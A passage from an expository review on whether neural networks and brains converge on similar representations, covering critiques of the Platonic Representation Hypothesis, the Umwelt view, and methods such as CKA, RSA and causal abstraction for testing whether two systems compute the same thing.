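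Suppose that two of these networks give every answer the same probability for every input. If both make "cat" eight times as likely as "dog" after a certain text, then in both networks

f(x) · (g(cat) − g(dog)) = log 8

Each pair of answers gives an equation like this. M independent equations are enough to solve for the M numbers in f(x). Comparing the solutions for the two networks gives f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix, so the two representations differ only by a linear map.

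A network with M units in its last representation needs at least M + 1 possible answers to supply enough equations. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments usually has enough. An image classifier with 1,000 categories and 2,048 units in its last representation has too few, so the representations of two such classifiers could differ by more than a linear map even if the classifiers always gave identical probabilities.

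The theorem applies exactly only to networks with identical predictions, which Roeder and colleagues associate with the limit of unlimited data and complete training. It also covers only the last representation before the output, and it can't explain why vision models resemble language models, because the two don't predict the same things. A linear match also isn't always good evidence of similarity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites an earlier result that a measure which ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish representations with at least as many units as there are test inputs, provided the inputs' activity patterns are linearly independent. With 1,024 images and 4,096 units, for example, a perfect linear match would not be evidence that two representations are similar.

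### Whether the growth in similarity is real

The hypothesis depends more on similarity scores rising as models improve than on how high the scores are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways a bigger model can score higher without being more similar to the model it is compared with.

Larger models can score as more similar by chance, because their layers are wider and more numerous. Global measures such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, and their chance score rises with the number of units per layer, while the chance score for nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't. Depth matters because researchers rarely know in advance which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give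 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that the images no longer went with them, and recomputed the best score over all layers. They repeated this many times and took as their threshold a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

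or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. They then reran Huh and colleagues' comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a refinement of the original.

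Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself can remove the global trend. The chance score for CKA varies by layer, and the highest one sets the threshold, even if the two models agree best at a different layer. If a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40, the raw score rises with size but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance score is the same at every layer.

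Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language model. Their trend is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the score at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right. Their evidence for it is thin, since they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. They also found that the trends depend on data preparation. Huh and colleagues trim extreme values before comparing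 representations. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the model reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. So even the local trend, which remains after calibration, can reverse under a reasonable change of method.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

The "local" neighbours may also not be very near, since they are the nearest ten, or 1%, in a set of only 1,024 images. In the six-photograph example, the tomato is a shared neighbour of the ambulance only because there is no third vehicle.

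In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the same 1,024 images and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. That is still far above chance, but the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours of a car might be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but cars of the same make in any pose for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

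Shi and colleagues object that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale, because ten neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the original image. They are right, but Koepke and colleagues also interpret the test as a check on finer and finer detail. In the same large collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so two models can agree on fine detail, although a vision model and a language model mostly don't.

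Missing information in the captions explains some of the gap. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increase the overlap, and Koepke and colleagues extended the test to captions of 500 words. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of images, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and remained well below that between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also reran the original comparison with 55 language models. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer and stronger models no longer followed the predicted rise in similarity to vision models. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by tests closer to predicting text.

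*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that local versus global is the wrong contrast. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on the numerical similarities between them, so the two measures differ in more than scale. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all the items with the shortest possible network of links (a *minimum spanning tree*), then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also grew with model size.

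They then gave each shared link a weight according to how well the two models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

As τ decreased and the test became stricter, the scores fell and their growth with size flattened out. But the strict settings are very strict. If one link is 10% longer than the other, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The models clearly don't converge on exact distances, but they may still roughly agree about them.

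The claim about global structure is less secure, because the minimum spanning trees mostly repeat the local result. Every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The other links matched more often than expected by chance, but no trend with size was established.

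In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that models agree on neighbours but not on distances because they share a list of which attributes each object has. A husky and a wolf are both furry, grey and four-legged, and an ambulance is none of these. One model may give more weight to fur and another to colour, which changes the distances, but in both the husky stays closer to the wolf than to the ambulance. To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Vision and language models often agreed better on these features than on the original activity.

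Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. This supports the idea that data drive the convergence, since models have more examples of common words to learn from. But it doesn't show that the convergence comes from the world itself. People choose what to photograph and write about, and much of what they produce ends up on the internet. Models could share broad categories because they all learn from data that reflect human interests.

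### What the agreement is about

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a philosophical objection that better measurements wouldn't remove. They draw on a problem that Jerry Fodor posed in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We want to call the second case a mistake, but if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and there was no mistake. The state could equally represent the pattern of light on the retina, which also causes it, and correlation alone can't determine which of these it represents.

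Overlap scores and CKA both measure correlations of this kind. Two models might group the same photographs because both represent dogs, or because both represent some texture or photographic style that usually appears with dogs. The score would be the same in either case, and a higher score wouldn't show which explanation is right. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence also fits the more modest claim that large datasets lead models to organise information in similar ways, which are useful whether or not they match reality.

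*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a different objection, that the supposed endpoint is the probability distribution of events in the world, which isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. Huh and colleagues can answer that their idealised learners converge on a definite table of PMI values. They also allow that an "event" may be only an index that links observations, with no further physical meaning. On that modest reading, the hypothesis concerns shared statistics, and Fodor's problem has little effect on it. The stronger reading, on which models are recovering reality itself, needs an account of what their states represent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes a similar view of identifiability theorems, arguing that they recover a class of equivalent representations, and that this fits the idea that we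 can know the world's structure better than it fits the idea that we can know its underlying nature.

Landau and Keren think the way to settle what a state represents is to look at its function. If later parts of a model use the state to answer questions about dogs, and those answers are wrong when a horse triggers the state, that is a reason to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse triggered it in error. Finding this out requires tracing what the rest of the model does with the state, which a comparison of similarities leaves out.

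## The view that each system's circumstances shape its computations

Landau and Keren propose that what an internal state represents depends on what the system does with it. If so, systems with different needs may represent the same world differently. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to explain convergence, arguing that networks and brains form similar representations where they developed under similar conditions. They doubt that there is one best representation for all of them to reach.

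The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) coined *Umwelt* as a technical term. Feiten (2022) explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that Uexküll thought each creature's private world of experience depends on its species, body, behaviour and surroundings. Bosch and colleagues also think an Umwelt depends on circumstances, but they don't require experience, so an artificial network can have one too. An animal's Umwelt depends on its senses, what its body can do, its goals, its energy supply and its surroundings, while a network's depends on its architecture, training data and objective. Bosch and colleagues call all of these *ecological constraints*.

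The constraints often conflict. Sharp vision helps some hunters, but it requires a lot of brain tissue. A human would need a brain about ten times larger to process everything in view as finely as the centre of gaze. An animal fleeing a predator needs a fast response to an approaching blur more than it needs a detailed picture. The best representation is therefore a compromise that varies between systems. A network that learns to tell dog breeds apart picks up different features from one that learns to find tumours, but neither has a better model of the world.

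On this view, two systems share computations to the extent that their constraints overlap. The overlap can be wide. For example, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation all reveal solid objects in an animal's path, so perhaps every animal represents them. Bosch and colleagues therefore accept that some representations may be universal, but they expect few to be.

### Differences as noise or as adaptation

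The rival views disagree most about what differences between models' representations mean. Bosch and colleagues associate convergence views with the "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Good models would share their representations, and each poor model would go wrong differently. Any differences between two models' representations would be noise or a sign of incomplete learning. If circumstances shape representations, the differences should instead be systematic and useful.

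Suppose researchers trained ten networks on photographs and ten on recorded echoes, varying only the random starting weights within each group. If two networks from different groups differed no more than two from the same group, the differences between the groups would look like noise. If certain features consistently appeared in one group but not the other, the differences would be systematic. To show that the differences were also useful, the researchers would have to find that each group performed its own task better with its own features.

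Bosch and colleagues argue against a strong version of the convergence view. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only from systems that do many tasks well, and they accept that a system with one narrow purpose might do better with a shortcut that ignores much of reality.

### Differences between species

Bees can't see red, but they can see ultraviolet light, which reveals flower markings that are invisible to us. Bats and dolphins find their way by echoes, and some migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. These abilities mainly show that animals take in different information. Two animals could still process different information by the same steps.

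The mantis shrimp, a predatory crustacean, illustrates the difficulty. Most animals have two to four types of colour receptor, and humans have three. According to *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, mantis shrimp have 12, and 20 input channels in all, counting those for polarised light and brightness. Yet in behavioural experiments, they are poor at telling apart colours that look distinct to humans.

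Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of neural computations*, discuss a possible explanation. Each receptor type responds to a narrow band of wavelengths, and the animal may identify a colour by whichever type responds most. This is fast and requires little processing in the brain. Primates compare signals from three broadly tuned receptor types, but several stages later, in the inferior temporal cortex, macaques have cells that each prefer a narrow range of colours. Zaidi and colleagues used recorded responses to 45 colours to simulate 279 of these cells, and identified each colour by the preference of the most active cell. This was fairly accurate, and accuracy improved markedly when they averaged the responses of cells with the same preference. They conclude that two largely unrelated animals with very different eyes may share a strategy for identifying colours.

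That would be agreement on an algorithm despite very different senses. But the simulation establishes only that a monkey's brain could identify colours this way. The account of the shrimp is also uncertain, because *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* reports signs that mantis shrimp do compare receptor types, by setting the signal of one against that of another. The paper also calls the reason for their many receptor types unclear, since having more than four adds little ability to tell colours apart. *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* makes the number of types even harder to explain. The mantis shrimp's colour vision certainly differs systematically from ours, but biologists don't yet know what makes it useful.

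Bosch and colleagues also cite evidence that how activity is coordinated across the brains of different species reflects their evolutionary relationships. This fits their hypothesis, but the species could also have simply inherited these patterns from common ancestors.

Differences between experiments can also look like differences between species. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared one set of small networks, trained with different learning rules, to recordings from humans and macaques. The results were similar for both species in early visual areas, but in inferior temporal cortex, the rules that gave the best match for one species didn't reliably do so for the other. The humans and macaques had seen different pictures, which accounted for part of this discrepancy.

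### Differences between people and between networks

People differ too, partly because of what they have learned. Bosch and colleagues cite studies that link reading, childhood experience with Pokémon and expertise with cars to specialised regions of visual cortex. Speakers of different languages also need to represent different sounds and grammatical distinctions. These are good examples of experience shaping representation, but a defender of contravariance would also expect them, because people who read perform a task that people who can't read do not.

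Other examples are weaker. Colour blindness is systematic, but it isn't obviously an adaptation to anything. Bosch and colleagues also write that people from different cultures can experience different illusions, but this is disputed. In one of the two papers they cite, Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argue that culture does not explain the best-known case, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal.

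Their evidence from artificial networks includes two findings: most image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and networks that start from different random weights end up different even when everything else is the same. The second finding doesn't support their argument well. Such networks share the same data, architecture and goal, so different circumstances can't explain why they differ. Either the differences are noise or the same constraints allow several solutions.

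A controlled experiment gives better support. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks with the same architecture on the same photographs and changed only the labels. Some networks learned the usual 1,000 categories, and others learned between 2 and 64 broad ones. The two groups represented the photographs in qualitatively different ways. When the broad categories came from a learned representation of the images, the networks could match visual cortex in humans and macaques at least as well as the 1,000-category network did. When the categories came from raw pixels, the match was worse than for an untrained network. Changing the training goal alone can therefore change what a network represents.

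### Whether the sample is too human

Many different networks resemble one another and the human brain, which may seem surprising if circumstances matter this much. Bosch and colleagues reply that the networks are less different than they look. People took the photographs and wrote the text that the networks learned from, and named the categories. Engineers designed even the label-free training methods to produce results useful to people, and they borrowed parts of the architecture from ideas about human vision. The systems may therefore resemble one another because they belong to one cluster suited to a human Umwelt, and we can't tell how far that cluster extends by studying only the systems in it.

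*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) is open to this objection. The study compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with human brain scans, and its title describes the results as evidence of convergent evolution. But the images all came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Testing more networks of the same sort wouldn't answer the objection. Huh and colleagues raised a version of it themselves, noting that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that run well on available chips, and that both could make models more alike.

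For language models, the shared architecture may matter as much as the shared data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and the shared statistics of text, rather than to a common model of reality. The random-weight result is a good reason to doubt raw similarity scores, but it doesn't show whether the remaining similarity comes from the statistics of text or from the structure of the world that the text describes.

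Scientific data are a better test, since the behaviour of molecules doesn't depend on a human point of view. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found significant agreement among models of molecules, materials and proteins that differed in architecture, type of input and training task. The agreement was stronger among better models. This is harder to explain as a side effect of human photography. Still, all these models are used to predict how matter behaves, so Bosch and colleagues could attribute the agreement to overlapping goals.

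The results from astronomy are more mixed. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) applied 36 pretrained models to pairs of observations of the same objects from different instruments. In all 139 comparisons, the two sets of representations shared more neighbours than expected by chance. They then fitted linear formulas to predict an object's redshift, the stretching of its light to longer wavelengths, from a model's representation of one survey's images. On new images from the same survey, the formulas explained about half of the variation in redshift on average. On images from the other survey, every formula did worse than guessing the average redshift. The two sets of representations grouped the objects similarly but encoded redshift differently. A different telescope is a little like a different sense organ, so the result fits the Umwelt view,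 although none of the models had been trained specifically to work across surveys.

### Whether the dispute is about words

Cao and Yamins can accept much of this. They wrote that systems should reach similar solutions if they share the same tasks and resources, and different ones otherwise. They also noted that humans, macaques and mice probably each have their own landscape of possible solutions. Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to use tasks within an animal's natural range. If an animal's circumstances are part of its task, a bee and a human differ because they do different tasks, so their differences don't count against contravariance.

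To that extent the disagreement is about wording. But if a task includes everything about a system, no two systems ever do the same task, and a different task can explain every difference between them. The claim that tasks force computations would be true but uninformative. The Umwelt hypothesis has a similar problem. Its defenders can explain any similarity between systems by an overlap in constraints, perhaps at what Bosch and colleagues call "a deeper structural level", and any difference by a lack of overlap. Neither view can be tested unless its defenders specify in advance which constraints matter.

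If a task is defined as only the mapping and the inputs it covers, part of the disagreement is empirical. Senses, surroundings and goals mostly affect the task itself, but energy budgets, wiring patterns and learning rules don't. Researchers can therefore hold the task fixed, vary the energy budget and see whether the algorithm changes, as it did in Qian and Pehlevan's memory networks. The contravariance principle implies that changing such factors should affect the algorithm less as the task gets harder. The Umwelt hypothesis doesn't imply this, so an experiment could favour one over the other.

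### The appeal to scale

Defenders of the Platonic view also reply that today's systems are too small or too specialised to have converged. A bee lacks both the information and the capacity that Huh and colleagues think convergence requires. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with more brain and more data would end up with human representations, because its other constraints would remain. They accept that one enormous model might contain every Umwelt. But it would need a way to select what matters in a given situation, and only parts of it would be good models of a human or a bee.

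Nobody can test this limit directly. Bigger models do not settle the matter either. Most of them learn from larger samples of the same photographs and text produced by people, so growing agreement among them could mean only that they fit the human cluster better. In astronomy, Duraphe and colleagues found no stronger agreement among larger models after accounting for architecture and representation width.

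### Mapping where agreement ends

Bosch and colleagues propose to test their view by training models under conditions much further from human ones. The models could learn from smells or echoes, pursue goals other than naming objects, and work with limited energy, limited wiring or a body. Researchers would then compare the models with several species to see which systems group together. If the systems still agreed far from human conditions, that would favour universality. If they split into groups that matched their constraints, that would favour the Umwelt hypothesis. If they differed in no particular pattern, that would suggest that many solutions work equally well.

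Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, carried out an early version of this experiment. The team, which included Yamins, recorded how well networks predicted the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex to 118 natural scenes. They started with VGG16, a deep network that earlier researchers had taken over from work on primates. Mice have blurrier vision and a shallower visual system, and nobody teaches them the names of objects. The team therefore tried smaller images, shallower networks and a label-free goal, which was to tell each photograph apart from all the others:

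| Network | Image width in pixels | Training goal | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 224 | Name the category | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | 64 | Name the category | 33.2% |
| VGG16 | 64 | Tell photographs apart | 37.8% |
| AlexNet (shallower) | 64 | Tell photographs apart | 41.3% |

The first network reached 56% of the score that one mouse's neurons get when predicting another's, and the last reached about 90%. Each change towards the mouse's circumstances improved the match. The goal explains only part of the improvement, since a shallow network with random weights and small images scored 32.8%, well above the fully trained network in the first row.

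The best training goal also depends on the animal and the sense. Earlier work had found that training with and without labels gave about equally good models of visual cortex in primates, but that training without labels was clearly better in mice. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) applied the same approach to simulated touch in rodents and found the two kinds of training about equal. But the objects in the touch study came from 117 classes that people recognise, and the best models of mouse vision learned from ImageNet, so both relied on training data organised around human categories.

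## What would show that two systems perform the same computation

The three views explain agreement between systems differently, but testing any of them requires a way to measure it. Researchers rely on five main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest: equal behaviour, prediction of one system's activity from the other's, similar geometry, matched single units, and matched effects of causal interventions.

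A small example shows how these tests can disagree. Psychologists test abstract thought in infants and animals by showing them two pairs of objects. The task is to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares two circuits that solve this task. Circuit A has one unit for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches, and its output compares the two. Circuit B has the same first unit, but its second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies that answer.

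| First pair | Second pair | Units in A | Units in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

### Behaviour

The circuits always give the same answer, so no test of accuracy could tell them apart. Mistakes can still distinguish algorithms, as in Marr's work on stereo vision. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown. A difference in behaviour is also more informative than a match, because two systems that give different outputs for the same input must differ internally, as *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) points out. But they need not differ everywhere,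 so a network that behaves unlike an animal could still be a good model of one area of its brain.

### Regression and geometry

To build an encoding model, researchers fit a regression on some inputs and test its predictions on others. The usual score, R², is the share of the variation in the target's activity that the regression predicts. Suppose we predict circuit A's units from circuit B's, and the four cases in the table are equally common. The regression predicts A's first unit perfectly (R² = 1) but can only guess the average for the second (R² = 0), so the mean R² is 0.5.

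B's units do determine A's second unit, which is 1 exactly when B's two units are equal. The regression misses this because no weighted sum of B's units can produce it. A low score can therefore occur even when the information is present. Nor does a high score prove that the system uses the information, and high scores are easier to get from large networks because the regression has thousands of units to combine. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Models with quite different architectures, training data and goals predicted the scans about equally well.

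*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems without fitting one to the other. In the method Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, researchers first measure how much a system's response patterns differ for every pair of inputs, often as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. They then correlate one system's table of these distances with the other's. This lets them compare a network with a brain scan without deciding which unit corresponds to which part of the scan.

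With only two units per circuit, straight-line distance works better than correlation for comparing patterns. In circuit A, the pattern for "same, same" is 1 away from "different, same" and 1.41 away from "different, different". In circuit B, the first distance is 1.41 and the second is 1. Across all six pairs of cases, the correlation between the two circuits' distances is −0.5.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure for comparing networks. Let X and Y hold the activity of two systems, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract from each column its mean. In its simplest, linear form,

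CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The top of the fraction adds up the squared inner products between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals an inner product between the systems' tables of similarities between inputs, so CKA compares geometry much as RSA does. The bottom keeps the score between 0 and 1.

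Rotating a system's activity or doubling all of it doesn't change CKA, but stretching it in one direction does. A regression can put a large weight on a faint signal, whereas a signal that is faint in either system contributes little to CKA.

CKA for the two circuits is 0.5, whereas RSA gave a negative correlation for the same activity. This is partly because the shared first unit raises CKA, and CKA can't fall below zero. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that widely used measures also often disagree about whether real networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Anyone claiming that two systems have similar geometry should therefore justify the choice of measure.

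### Single units and interventions

Matching single units is stricter, because it doesn't allow units to be mixed. The first units of the two circuits match perfectly, since both are 1 exactly when the first pair matches, but they affect the output differently. If both pairs match and an experimenter forces the first unit in each circuit from 1 to 0, circuit A's output changes from 1 to 0, while circuit B's stays at 1 because it depends only on the second unit.

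Suppose each circuit also had a spare unit that held the quantity it lacks but wasn't connected to the output. The three units in A would then have the same activity as the three in B on every input. Regression, RSA, CKA and unit matching would all give perfect scores, and only the intervention would show that the circuits reach the answer differently. More recordings wouldn't help, because the circuits differ in what the activity causes.

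The order from weak to strong has exceptions. Two networks could run the same algorithm on different mixtures of units and so fail a test that compares single units. Some interventions are also stronger tests than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of methods for explaining networks, describes a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If an experimenter switches off one unit, the output is still correct, so either unit alone looks like the whole mechanism. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both matter.

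### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* turns evidence from interventions into a formal test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and propose a map τ from the network's activity to the values of these variables. A companion map ω pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention on the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if, for every such intervention,

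τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Most researchers use *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, but replace part of its activity with the activity recorded on another input. Suppose the first input has two matching pairs, and the second has a mismatched first pair and a matching second pair. If we run circuit A's algorithm on the first input but take the "first pair" variable from the second input, the answer changes from yes to no. A network that implements the algorithm should also change its answer when we copy over the corresponding activity. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

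Geiger and other colleagues had earlier applied this test to a network trained on the task of the two pairs. They found no sets of individual units that corresponded to the variables of circuit A. Circuit A did fit when they rotated the axes of a hidden layer, so that each variable could correspond to a mixture of units. This is good evidence that the network works roughly like circuit A, but it depends on allowing the rotation, and it isn't obvious which other maps to allow.

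Circuit B shows the danger of allowing maps that are too flexible. We could define a new variable that is 1 when B's two units are equal, so that it has the same value as A's second unit. To change the "first pair" variable while holding the new one fixed, we have to change both of B's units, and then the output changes just as it does in A. Circuit B therefore counts as an implementation of A's algorithm under this map, which it couldn't under a linear one.

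Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions the network implements every algorithm for its task that it has room for. The main conditions are that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, that every output can be produced from each layer, and that the network solves the task. Roughly, the result holds because a complicated enough map can run the algorithm itself. It can decode the input from the network's activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activity so that the network produces that answer.

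In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, networks passed interchange-intervention tests even when they couldn't do the task. The researchers gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which name is repeated and answers with the other. With a flexible non-linear map, models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. In a model that began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, while a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

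Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in another way. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of their activity and its position in the size of that activity. But if any map is allowed, passing the test is almost no evidence that two systems perform the same computation. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

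Testing the map on new kinds of input helps show whether two systems perform the same computation. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if an unrestricted map links the two, but they argue that the algorithm explains the system only if it helps predict what the system does in new cases. If a child compares pairs as circuit A does, and can tell up from down, then the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. This standard is reasonable, and it lets us test a claim about algorithms without first settling how networks encode information. But the evidence for an algorithm is then limited by the range of new cases tested.

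### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an algorithm, even if that algorithm is unknown. They call two interpretations (algorithmic descriptions of models) equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

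Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so the researchers sample some. They find the components that a model relies on for a task, then alter the others to produce variants that should still use the same algorithm. They check whether a variant's activity is closer to its parent's or the other model's, using how well a linear map turns one into the other as the measure. If the two models share an algorithm, variants should be closer to their own parents only about half the time. The resulting score, *congruity*, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variants are always closer to their own parents.

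Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. They then built the programs into networks and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

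They then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in a family also share their general design and much of their training, which could make their activity similar regardless of the algorithm they use.

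The definition also depends on the level of detail. If an interpretation treats a whole model as a single step, every network with the right outputs implements it, and all solutions to a task count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva therefore fix the level of detail before comparing interpretations. A formal definition doesn't remove this problem of grain, which Bechtel and Mundale raised about multiple realizability.

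### Random networks and dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining networks have similar problems. Its first example is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activity. Probes on BERT, a language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance even when BERT's weights were random. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this, because the network's activity does contain the information. Words such as "awful" are in the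 input, and random layers scramble them without erasing them.

The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many untrained networks of the same design. If k out of B untrained networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In the reviews experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained networks. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the untrained networks.

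A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activity as it processed their names. The model's initial representations of the words already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing these representations through layers with random weights lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers gave better predictions than the random ones, so training had added something, but far less than comparing their R² with zero would suggest.

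Researchers can test a probe by training it on randomly assigned labels. If it can learn them, it is flexible enough to find meaningless patterns. When researchers compare two systems, they can shuffle which inputs go together, as Gröger and colleagues did with images and captions, to see what score arises by chance.

None of these controls shows that the task causes a resemblance, because the training data could cause it instead. To separate the two, researchers also need networks trained on the same data for a different or meaningless task, such as Chowers and Weiss's networks trained on random labels.

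### The NeuroAI Turing test

Comparisons between models and brains need an upper limit on the score as well as a baseline. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every response. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by repeating inputs and measuring how well the responses agree. Feather and colleagues recommend dividing the raw score by the square root of the product of the recordings' consistency and the fitted predictions' consistency. If these are 0.9 and 0.4, the divisor is 0.6, and a raw correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.5.

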